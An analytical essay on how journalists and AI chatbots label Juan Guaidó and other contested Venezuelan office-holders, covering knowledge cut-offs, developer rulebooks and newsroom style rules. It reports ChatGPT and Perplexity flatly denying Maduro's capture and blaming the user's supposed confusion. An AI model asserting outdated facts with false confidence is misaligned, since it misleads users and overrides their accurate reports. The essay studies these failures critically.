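### Why ordinary updating goes wrong in Venezuela

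*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of a Chinese reasoning model, includes an example in which researchers asked the model who the American president was. With no further information, DeepSeek-R1 cited its last update in July 2024 and answered that the president in 2025 "has not been determined". The researchers then asked about 2025 and supplied a passage about Trump's victory in November 2024. The model reasoned that the winner would take office on 20 January and named Trump.

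In the United States, it is usually safe to assume that the winner of a presidential election takes office. Applying that assumption to reports that Edmundo González won Venezuela's July 2024 election would lead a language model to describe him as president from January 2025, although he has never governed.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a more direct method of updating. The researchers gave models invented news stories, including one in which a Sofia Carrasco is sworn in as president of Chile. They told the model that the news superseded everything it had previously learned about who led the country, then asked it to name the leader.

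Updating an office-holder's name from news reports is reasonable for an ordinary handover. But on 23 January 2019, real news reports described Juan Guaidó taking an oath as president of Venezuela, and a model that followed this rule would have replaced Maduro with him that afternoon. A model first needs to establish whether a report describes a transfer of power or only a claim to it.

Tests like these need an answer key with one correct name for each office. In 2020, the correct answer to "Who is the president of Venezuela?" would have been Maduro if the key's author went by who controlled the country, or Guaidó if the author followed the US government. A model could score full marks on either key by adopting its author's politics. The tests can therefore detect outdated facts and wrong referents, but they are of little use for studying one-sided labels, which made up most of the dispute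 while Guaidó held the title.

### Maduro's capture as an unplanned test

Hours after Maduro's capture on 3 January 2026, the magazine Wired asked the free versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 gave up-to-date answers, and Gemini cited 15 sources, according to *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro was still in power. It blamed the user's supposed confusion on factors such as sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, which sells itself as a search service, also denied the capture.

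Wired called such mistakes "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cut-off. ChatGPT's training text ended in September 2024 and Claude's also ended well before the raid, but Claude answered correctly because it searched the web. When the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, this time it searched and answered correctly (*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?*, CJR, 2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre concluded that the fault lay in how the system decides when to search, and called it a product defect.

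Accounts differ on when the fault was fixed. Gary Marcus wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that it seemed to have been patched within a couple of hours. But in Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), an Indian journalist's informal test dated 5 January, ChatGPT still denied that Maduro had been captured, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. Different users may have got different answers, or the journalist may have asked before the fix. Either way, the Tow Center's main point holds, because better searching corrected the answer without new training.

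Perplexity wrote that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and denied, without giving a date, that the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. CJR considers the answer technically accurate because of the date, but this is too generous, since the date applies only to the statement about Maduro's office.

These tests included no questions about Guaidó. A question about him might be less likely to trigger a web search because he looks like a historical subject, though AI companies do not disclose what triggers one. Searching does not guarantee a current answer either. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* reported an informal test in which chatbots were still partly out of date with web search switched on.

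### Wording when the facts are not in doubt

Research on how language models describe disputed legitimacy has focused on territory. In *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023), Castillo Eslava, Mougan and colleagues asked ChatGPT what Crimea, the West Bank and Transnistria were, who each should belong to, and who had rights over it. They asked these questions on 28 December 2022, two days before the Venezuelan deputies voted to abolish Guaidó's post, then compared the answers with United Nations resolutions and Wikipedia.

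ChatGPT leaned towards Ukraine on Crimea and towards Palestine on the West Bank, as the UN and Wikipedia did. On Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, its answer was neutral, while the UN and Wikipedia favoured Moldova. These results are dated, since they come from one early chatbot on one day, but similar questions would work well in a test about Guaidó. Asking "Who is Juan Guaidó?" would show which label a model uses when nobody mentions a dispute, and asking "Who was the rightful president of Venezuela in 2020?" would show how it responds when the user raises one.

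Comparing models' answers with the UN's position would work less well for Venezuela than for Crimea. The General Assembly passed a resolution on Crimea's status, but for Venezuela it only decided whose envoys could take the country's seat. A researcher who treated that decision as the correct answer would count every mention of Guaidó's recognition as a deviation.

A useful test would also put the same questions in English and Spanish, because "interim president" and *presidente encargado* appear in different bodies of text, written by different newspapers and governments. It would record which pages the model retrieved, too. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models draw on less local and less diverse news than search engines do. In one example, about an American veteran whom Venezuela released in 2025, the first six sources Grok 3 cited were five American news organisations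 and the Economic Times of India.

American sources are a natural choice for a story about an American prisoner, so that example alone proves little. The general finding matters more for Guaidó, because a model that relies mainly on American coverage will pick up the American argument over "opposition leader" and "interim president" but little of the Venezuelan one. Adding Venezuelan pages would help, although some outlets there choose their words under legal threat.

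### The developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, several times in 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution and published a long new version in January 2026.

Under the Model Spec, a model should by default take an objective point of view on contested political subjects, describing the significant positions fairly and giving more weight to those with better support. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should offer balanced information and use neutral terms instead of loaded ones. These standards rule out an unexplained "President Guaidó" and probably an unexplained "self-proclaimed" too, but they don't settle what to write instead. "Better support" is especially hard to judge here, because Guaidó lost most of his foreign backing while the constitutional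 argument stayed the same.

Both companies also want their models to be open about uncertainty. The Model Spec lists information that may be outdated as one reason to express uncertainty, and under the constitution, Claude's confidence should match the evidence. ChatGPT's flat denial of Maduro's capture fell short of OpenAI's standard. A model can still state without qualification that Guaidó's post ended in January 2023, but it should give a date or run a new search when it states who governs Venezuela today.

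The constitution applies its honesty rules to *sincere assertions*, meaning statements that Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. A persuasive essay or role-play that the user requests does not count as lying. The Model Spec likewise lets a model present the best case for a viewpoint on request. A model can therefore write a student a speech for a Guaidó supporter in 2019 that says "President Guaidó" throughout. If the student then asks whether Guaidó really was president, the answer is a sincere assertion, and the model should explain the dispute.

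The distinction is harder to apply when readers will see the text but not the request. Suppose a user asks the model for a short website biography that calls Guaidó "the legitimate president of Venezuela". The user knows where the phrase came from, but the website's readers would take it as a statement of fact. The model could write the biography as asked and tell the user that the title is disputed and out of date, so that the user at least knows about the problem when deciding whether to use it.

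## Rules for dropping a contested title, tested on the dates

A writer could have used any of seven reasonable rules to decide when to stop calling Guaidó interim president. One would have excluded the title from the start, five give end dates that span almost four years, and one gives no date.

| Use the title only while... | It ends on | What happened then |
|---|---|---|
| he has effective control of the country | Never usable | He never governed inside Venezuela |
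| the 30 days of Article 233 are running, counted from his oath | 22 February 2019 | The deadline passed without an election |
| the 2015 National Assembly is within its term | 5 January 2021 | A new assembly took its seats |
| the European Union supports his claim | 6 or 25 January 2021 | Joint EU texts described him without a presidential title |
| the United States uses it | 4 January 2023 | An American official confirmed the change |
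| the body that conferred it stands by it | 30 December 2022 or 5 January 2023 | The deputies voted to abolish the post; the reform took effect |
| most reliable sources use it | No fixed date | Nobody has counted |

A fair rule should also apply to a claimant the writer dislikes. A writer who abandons a rule when it helps such a claimant is only expressing a preference. Guaidó's admirers can test each rule on Delcy Rodríguez, who has held a very similar title in Caracas since January 2026, and Maduro's admirers can test it on Guaidó.

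### Control and constitutional deadlines

Effective control is the easiest rule to apply, because anyone can see who commands the army and runs the ministries. The Associated Press used roughly similar reasoning when it called the fighting in Iran a "war" because it met the dictionary definition, although no country had declared one, according to PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules Around the Iran War, Tax Season, Golf and More* (2026). By the same reasoning, a president is whoever does a president's work. But a presidency is also a legal office, and under this rule a general who seized power in a coup would immediately become president. Guaidó, meanwhile, would have no more claim to the title than any other citizen who declared himself president, even though more than 50 governments accepted his claim.

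The control rule does work for disliked claimants. Under it, someone who detested Maduro would have had to call him president in 2020, and someone who detests Rodríguez has to call her acting president now. AP's *Venezuela's opposition candidate Edmundo González calls for presidential elections* (2026) uses "interim President Delcy Rodríguez" in its own voice, while describing González as the man several countries recognised as the legitimate winner in 2024. That fits the control rule, but Washington also recognises Rodríguez, which could explain the wording equally well.

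The thirty-day rule comes from the clause Guaidó relied on, and anyone could work out the date in advance. But he missed the deadline for holding an election because Maduro controlled the electoral council. A rule that ends a challenger's title when no election is held rewards an incumbent who prevents one.

Rodríguez has stayed in office past her deadlines while controlling the whole state. When the first one passed in April 2026, Infobae's *Delcy Rodríguez continúa al frente de Venezuela pese al vencimiento del plazo* (2026) predicted that the supreme tribunal would approve her stay afterwards. After the last one passed in July, jurists whom Lombardi cites held that she had to leave office. But La Opinión's *Delcy Rodríguez asume como presidenta encargada de Venezuela* (2026) explains that the National Assembly decides whether a temporary absence has become permanent. Her brother presides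 over the assembly. In September, Aristegui Noticias' *¿Habrá elecciones en Venezuela?* (2026) still called her the *mandataria encargada*, roughly "leader in charge".

If Guaidó's title lapsed in February 2019, then by the same reasoning hers lapsed in July 2026 at the latest. That is a defensible legal position, but it leaves a reporter without a title for the person who governs Venezuela. A reporter can mention the missed deadline in a separate sentence, such as "her constitutional mandate expired in July", but it is a poor guide to what to call her.

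The assembly's term is a better basis for a rule. Guaidó claimed the presidency as head of the 2015 National Assembly, and deputies elected for five years cannot keep their seats indefinitely just because they reject the next election. Sixty countries also rejected that election, though. A writer can treat the old mandate as over without accepting the new assembly, but must then apply the same reasoning to Maduro, whose second term depended on whether the 2018 vote was valid. The writer therefore has to judge elections to use this rule on a disliked claimant, and most people want a rule so that they can avoid doing that. The rule gives no date for dropping Rodríguez's title before January 2031, when the disputed presidential term ends, because a vice-president has no fixed term.

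### Following a government's usage

The EU's wording has one advantage as a guide. All member governments must agree on it, so it seldom reflects one leader's quarrel. But in January 2021, an editor following the EU would have had to infer a decision from a missing phrase, which Reuters and AP interpreted in opposite ways. The unanimity requirement also protects a disliked claimant only if the writer keeps following the EU after it changes its position.

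American usage had more practical force because banks and courts acted on it. It is still a poor guide for writers, since a government may recognise somebody in order to help him. Governments also try to impose their vocabulary. In January 2025 Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico become the "Gulf of America". AP advised users of its stylebook to keep the original name while acknowledging the new one, and the White House barred AP reporters from events, as Poynter (2025) reported. AP replied that the stylebook was guidance and did not follow "any particular agenda", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). An editor who had adopted "interim president" in 2019 only because Washington used it would have had no ready reason to refuse "Gulf of America".

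When a claimant is disliked, this rule gives a different answer each time policy changes. A writer who follows Washington calls Guaidó president until January 2023, names no sitting president for the next three years, and then accepts Rodríguez, whom Guaidó called an "interim dictator" in his interview with CBS News. A writer who follows Moscow calls Maduro president until his capture.

The American date also depended on the assembly's decision, according to the official who confirmed it to Axios, so a writer might as well look directly at what the assembly did.

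### The body that conferred the title

The assembly put Guaidó's title into its transition statute in February 2019 and removed it with effect from 5 January 2023. A rule that follows the assembly's decision has the great strength of binding his supporters too. After that date, even someone who had accepted every step of the opposition's argument had no grounds for calling him interim president in the present tense. Brewer-Carías held that the office passed automatically to the head of the assembly, but by then the deputies had chosen somebody else to lead it. Between the vote to remove the title and 5 January, a careful report could still have used it if it also mentioned the vote.

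American newsrooms apply similar reasoning to official names. In September 2025 Trump authorised "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, but only Congress can change the legal name. Most news organisations therefore keep the old name in straight news coverage, according to SAN's *‘Department of War’ branding is new, but the legal title hasn’t changed*. By Poynter's summary, AP accepted Trump's change of Denali to Mount McKinley because he had the authority to rename the mountain, whereas the Gulf of Mexico's name was global. Mediaite's *AP Issues New Style Guidance* also attributed the difference to the national border. The Los Angeles Times rejected "Gulf of America" on similar grounds, saying in Nieman Lab's *Trump wants news outlets to get on board with “Gulf of America”* (2025) that an American president cannot rename places outside American territory.

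In these cases, people broadly agree on who has authority over the name. Nobody disputes, for example, that Congress can rename a federal department. In Venezuela, though, the assembly and the supreme tribunal each claimed final authority. Wikipedia's page on official names gives this problem as a reason for caution, because competing authorities may each have a name that is in some sense official.

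A claimant's friends can also preserve a title for a long time. Phil Gunson of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Axios that Guaidó's presidency had become a "self-perpetuating thesis". If 22 of the 72 deputies who voted for abolition had voted to keep the post instead, the motion would have lost by one vote. Rodríguez is more secure, since the tribunal that put her in charge has shown no sign of removing her. The rule may therefore permit a disliked claimant's title much longer than the writer would like. It also cannot justify adopting a title in the first place, because any group can give one to its leader. But it does set a firm outer limit, because writers should stop using a title in the present tense when the institution behind the claim withdraws it, whatever they thought of the claim.

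### Majority usage

Many published style rules follow common usage because readers understand the names they already know. The New York Times told Nieman Lab that it reflects "settled, common usage" in disputed place names, and AP reviews its guidance partly to do the same. Under Wikipedia's more detailed article titles policy, editors generally choose the name used by a significant majority of independent, reliable English-language sources. When a name changes, they give extra weight to sources written after the change, and they do not try to predict future usage. The policy allows a name that isn't neutral, such as "Alexander the Great", if it is still in common use.

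The policy covers article headings, and Wikipedia's article on Guaidó simply uses his name, so the policy applies to his title only by analogy. Even then, it gives no date for dropping the title. The bare title may never have been the majority usage, since several large American newsrooms preferred "opposition leader". Editors struggle to say when usage has changed even for subjects that are constantly in the news. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, describes their long argument over whether to rename the article on Twitter. After the company moved to x.com in May 2024, opponents of renaming still maintained that "Twitter" was more prominent in reliable sources. A change in usage is harder to date for Guaidó, because he has probably received much less coverage since 2022.

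This rule can be fair to a disliked claimant if the writer settles on the list of sources before counting. Otherwise one writer will count Sputnik and outlets aligned with it, another will count the Washington Free Beacon and outlets aligned with it, and both will find the majority they wanted. Under an exception in the policy, editors often avoid ambiguous or inaccurate names even when they are the most common. This exception is useful in 2026 because "Venezuela's interim president" now usually means Rodríguez.

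### Always attributing the title

A writer can avoid choosing among these rules by always attributing the title to those who recognise it, rather than asserting it. "The United States recognises Guaidó as interim president" was true in 2020 and needed only a change of tense in 2023. AP attributed the title within hours of the oath. Its story opens with a twenty-word sentence reporting that Trump said the United States was recognising the president of the opposition-led assembly as interim president, and names Guaidó in the next sentence.

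Attribution in a headline is awkward but possible. On the day of the oath, WUWF, a public broadcaster in Florida, carried NPR's "Venezuelan Opposition Leader Guaidó Declares Himself President, With U.S. Backing", which fits Guaidó's claim and his main foreign supporter into ten words. A headline of that length is less suited to later stories, where his surname alone is usually enough. CJR's *War Games* (2025) suggests a similar way to avoid the dispute over the name "Department of War", since reporters can keep writing "the Pentagon".

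A more serious problem is that attribution can create false balance. Attributing Guaidó's title to Washington and Maduro's to Moscow is accurate, but it suggests two comparable governments when only Maduro's had soldiers and tax offices. A writer can avoid this by attributing claims about who is the rightful president and stating plainly who controls the country. The writer also has to choose which of Guaidó's supporters to name. "Recognised by the United States" makes him sound like Washington's appointee, while "recognised by more than 50 countries" makes his support sound broader but leaves out the countries that did not recognise him.

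Attributing a title also differs from sneering at it. Wikipedia's guidance on wording lists "so-called", "purported" and scare quotes among the expressions of doubt that editors should watch for. La Nación's *Delcy Rodríguez juró como presidenta interina de Venezuela* (2026) calls Rodríguez *presidenta interina* in the newspaper's own voice, but embeds a social media post from Monitoreamos that says she took the oath "illegitimately" and puts *presidenta encargada* in quotation marks. Left-wing writers had used the same marks on Guaidó in 2019. "The tribunal put her in charge as *presidenta encargada*" is more informative than the quotation marks, and her opponents could accept it too.

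Partisans object that attribution is evasive when the answer is clear. The Washington Free Beacon argued that any fair reading of the constitution made Guaidó president, so attributing the title presented a fact as an opinion. An essayist who believes this can argue for it and then use the title, but a reporter who hasn't made that argument has no reason to assume its conclusion, especially when Guaidó's own lawyers disagreed about the relevant article of the constitution.

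### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose an American official wrote in February 2020: "Interim President Guaidó met President Trump at the White House." The meeting did take place, and American officials routinely used the title. In a government statement, the title misled few readers because they could see that it expressed American policy.

A news report from the same week should not have copied it, because a reader who knew nothing about Venezuela would have assumed that Guaidó governed the country. A better version is: "Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, met President Trump at the White House. More than 50 countries, including the United States, recognise him as interim president, but Nicolás Maduro controls the government and the army." This adds 25 words, but a report needs them only once. "Head of the National Assembly" would have worked less well that month because Luis Parra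 claimed the same post.

A history written in 2026 could say: "In February 2020 Trump received Juan Guaidó at the White House. The United States recognised Guaidó as interim president from January 2019 to January 2023, while Maduro governed Venezuela." Only adding dates to the title, as in "Guaidó, interim president from 2019 to 2023", would make clear that he is no longer in office but would still assert that he once was. A historian who has defended Guaidó's reading of Article 233 may want to assert that, but others should keep the attribution to the United States.

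A historian who quotes the official directly should keep every word, including "Interim President", and give the speaker and the date beside the quotation. Changing the title would hide the policy that makes the sentence worth quoting. Paraphrase is riskier, because "The official said that Interim President Guaidó had met Trump" leaves readers unsure whether the official or the historian is giving him the title. A newspaper can also leave "Interim President" in a 2020 article in its archive, as long as readers can see the date. The American military officers' association MOAA took a similar approach when it began using "Department of War". It decided not to update material it had published before Trump's order, and to let partners' texts keep their own style.

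A translator should keep the title too, as in "El presidente encargado Guaidó se reunió con el presidente Trump en la Casa Blanca." Either *encargado* or *interino* is faithful enough. In 2026 NTN24's *Delcy Rodríguez y Diosdado Cabello "son el mismo régimen"* called Guaidó *expresidente interino*, but a translator should not add *ex-* to a sentence from 2020, because the official did not write it. The translation reports someone else's statement and misleads only if it appears without its date.

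### When a user dictates the title

Suppose that in 2026 a user asks an AI system to write Guaidó a letter beginning "Dear Interim President Guaidó". The title is out of date, and the system may have information showing this. Writing the letter is still not dishonest in itself, because it goes out under the user's name and Guaidó knows the post no longer exists. Americans also often address former presidents and ambassadors by their old titles, so a salutation is weak evidence that somebody holds an office now. Anthropic's distinction between Claude's sincere assertions and text written at a user's request supports the same answer.

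The user is the person most likely to be misled, because they may believe that Guaidó still holds the post. The system should therefore write the salutation as requested and add, outside the letter, a note that the post ended on 5 January 2023 and that "Mr Guaidó" is a safe alternative. If the user has already shown that they know this, the note is unnecessary and may come across as a lecture. Changing the salutation without telling the user would be worse than following the instruction, because they might send the letter believing it still contained the words they chose.

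An AI system writes for many people, so its habit of using an outdated title could spread that title widely, even if the same habit would be harmless in one secretary. This is a reasonable objection for web pages and press releases, which strangers read and later models may learn from. It is much weaker for a private letter to Guaidó, who already knows the facts.

The system should treat other claimants the same way. If it will write "Interim President Guaidó", it should also write "President Maduro" in a letter to the defendant in New York and "President-elect González" in a letter to the opposition's 2024 candidate. Writing one of these titles without comment while arguing about another would be taking sides, even if the system could justify each response separately.

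The answer changes when the title is part of a factual claim. If the letter tells Guaidó that as interim president he can order the Bank of England to release Venezuela's gold, the system should explain that he no longer has that authority before drafting any further. If the letter is to the bank and presents Guaidó as the current interim president with authority over the account, the outdated title could mislead a reader who might act on it. The system should decline to write that claim and offer an accurate one, for example that Britain recognised him as interim president when he appointed the central bank's board in 2019.
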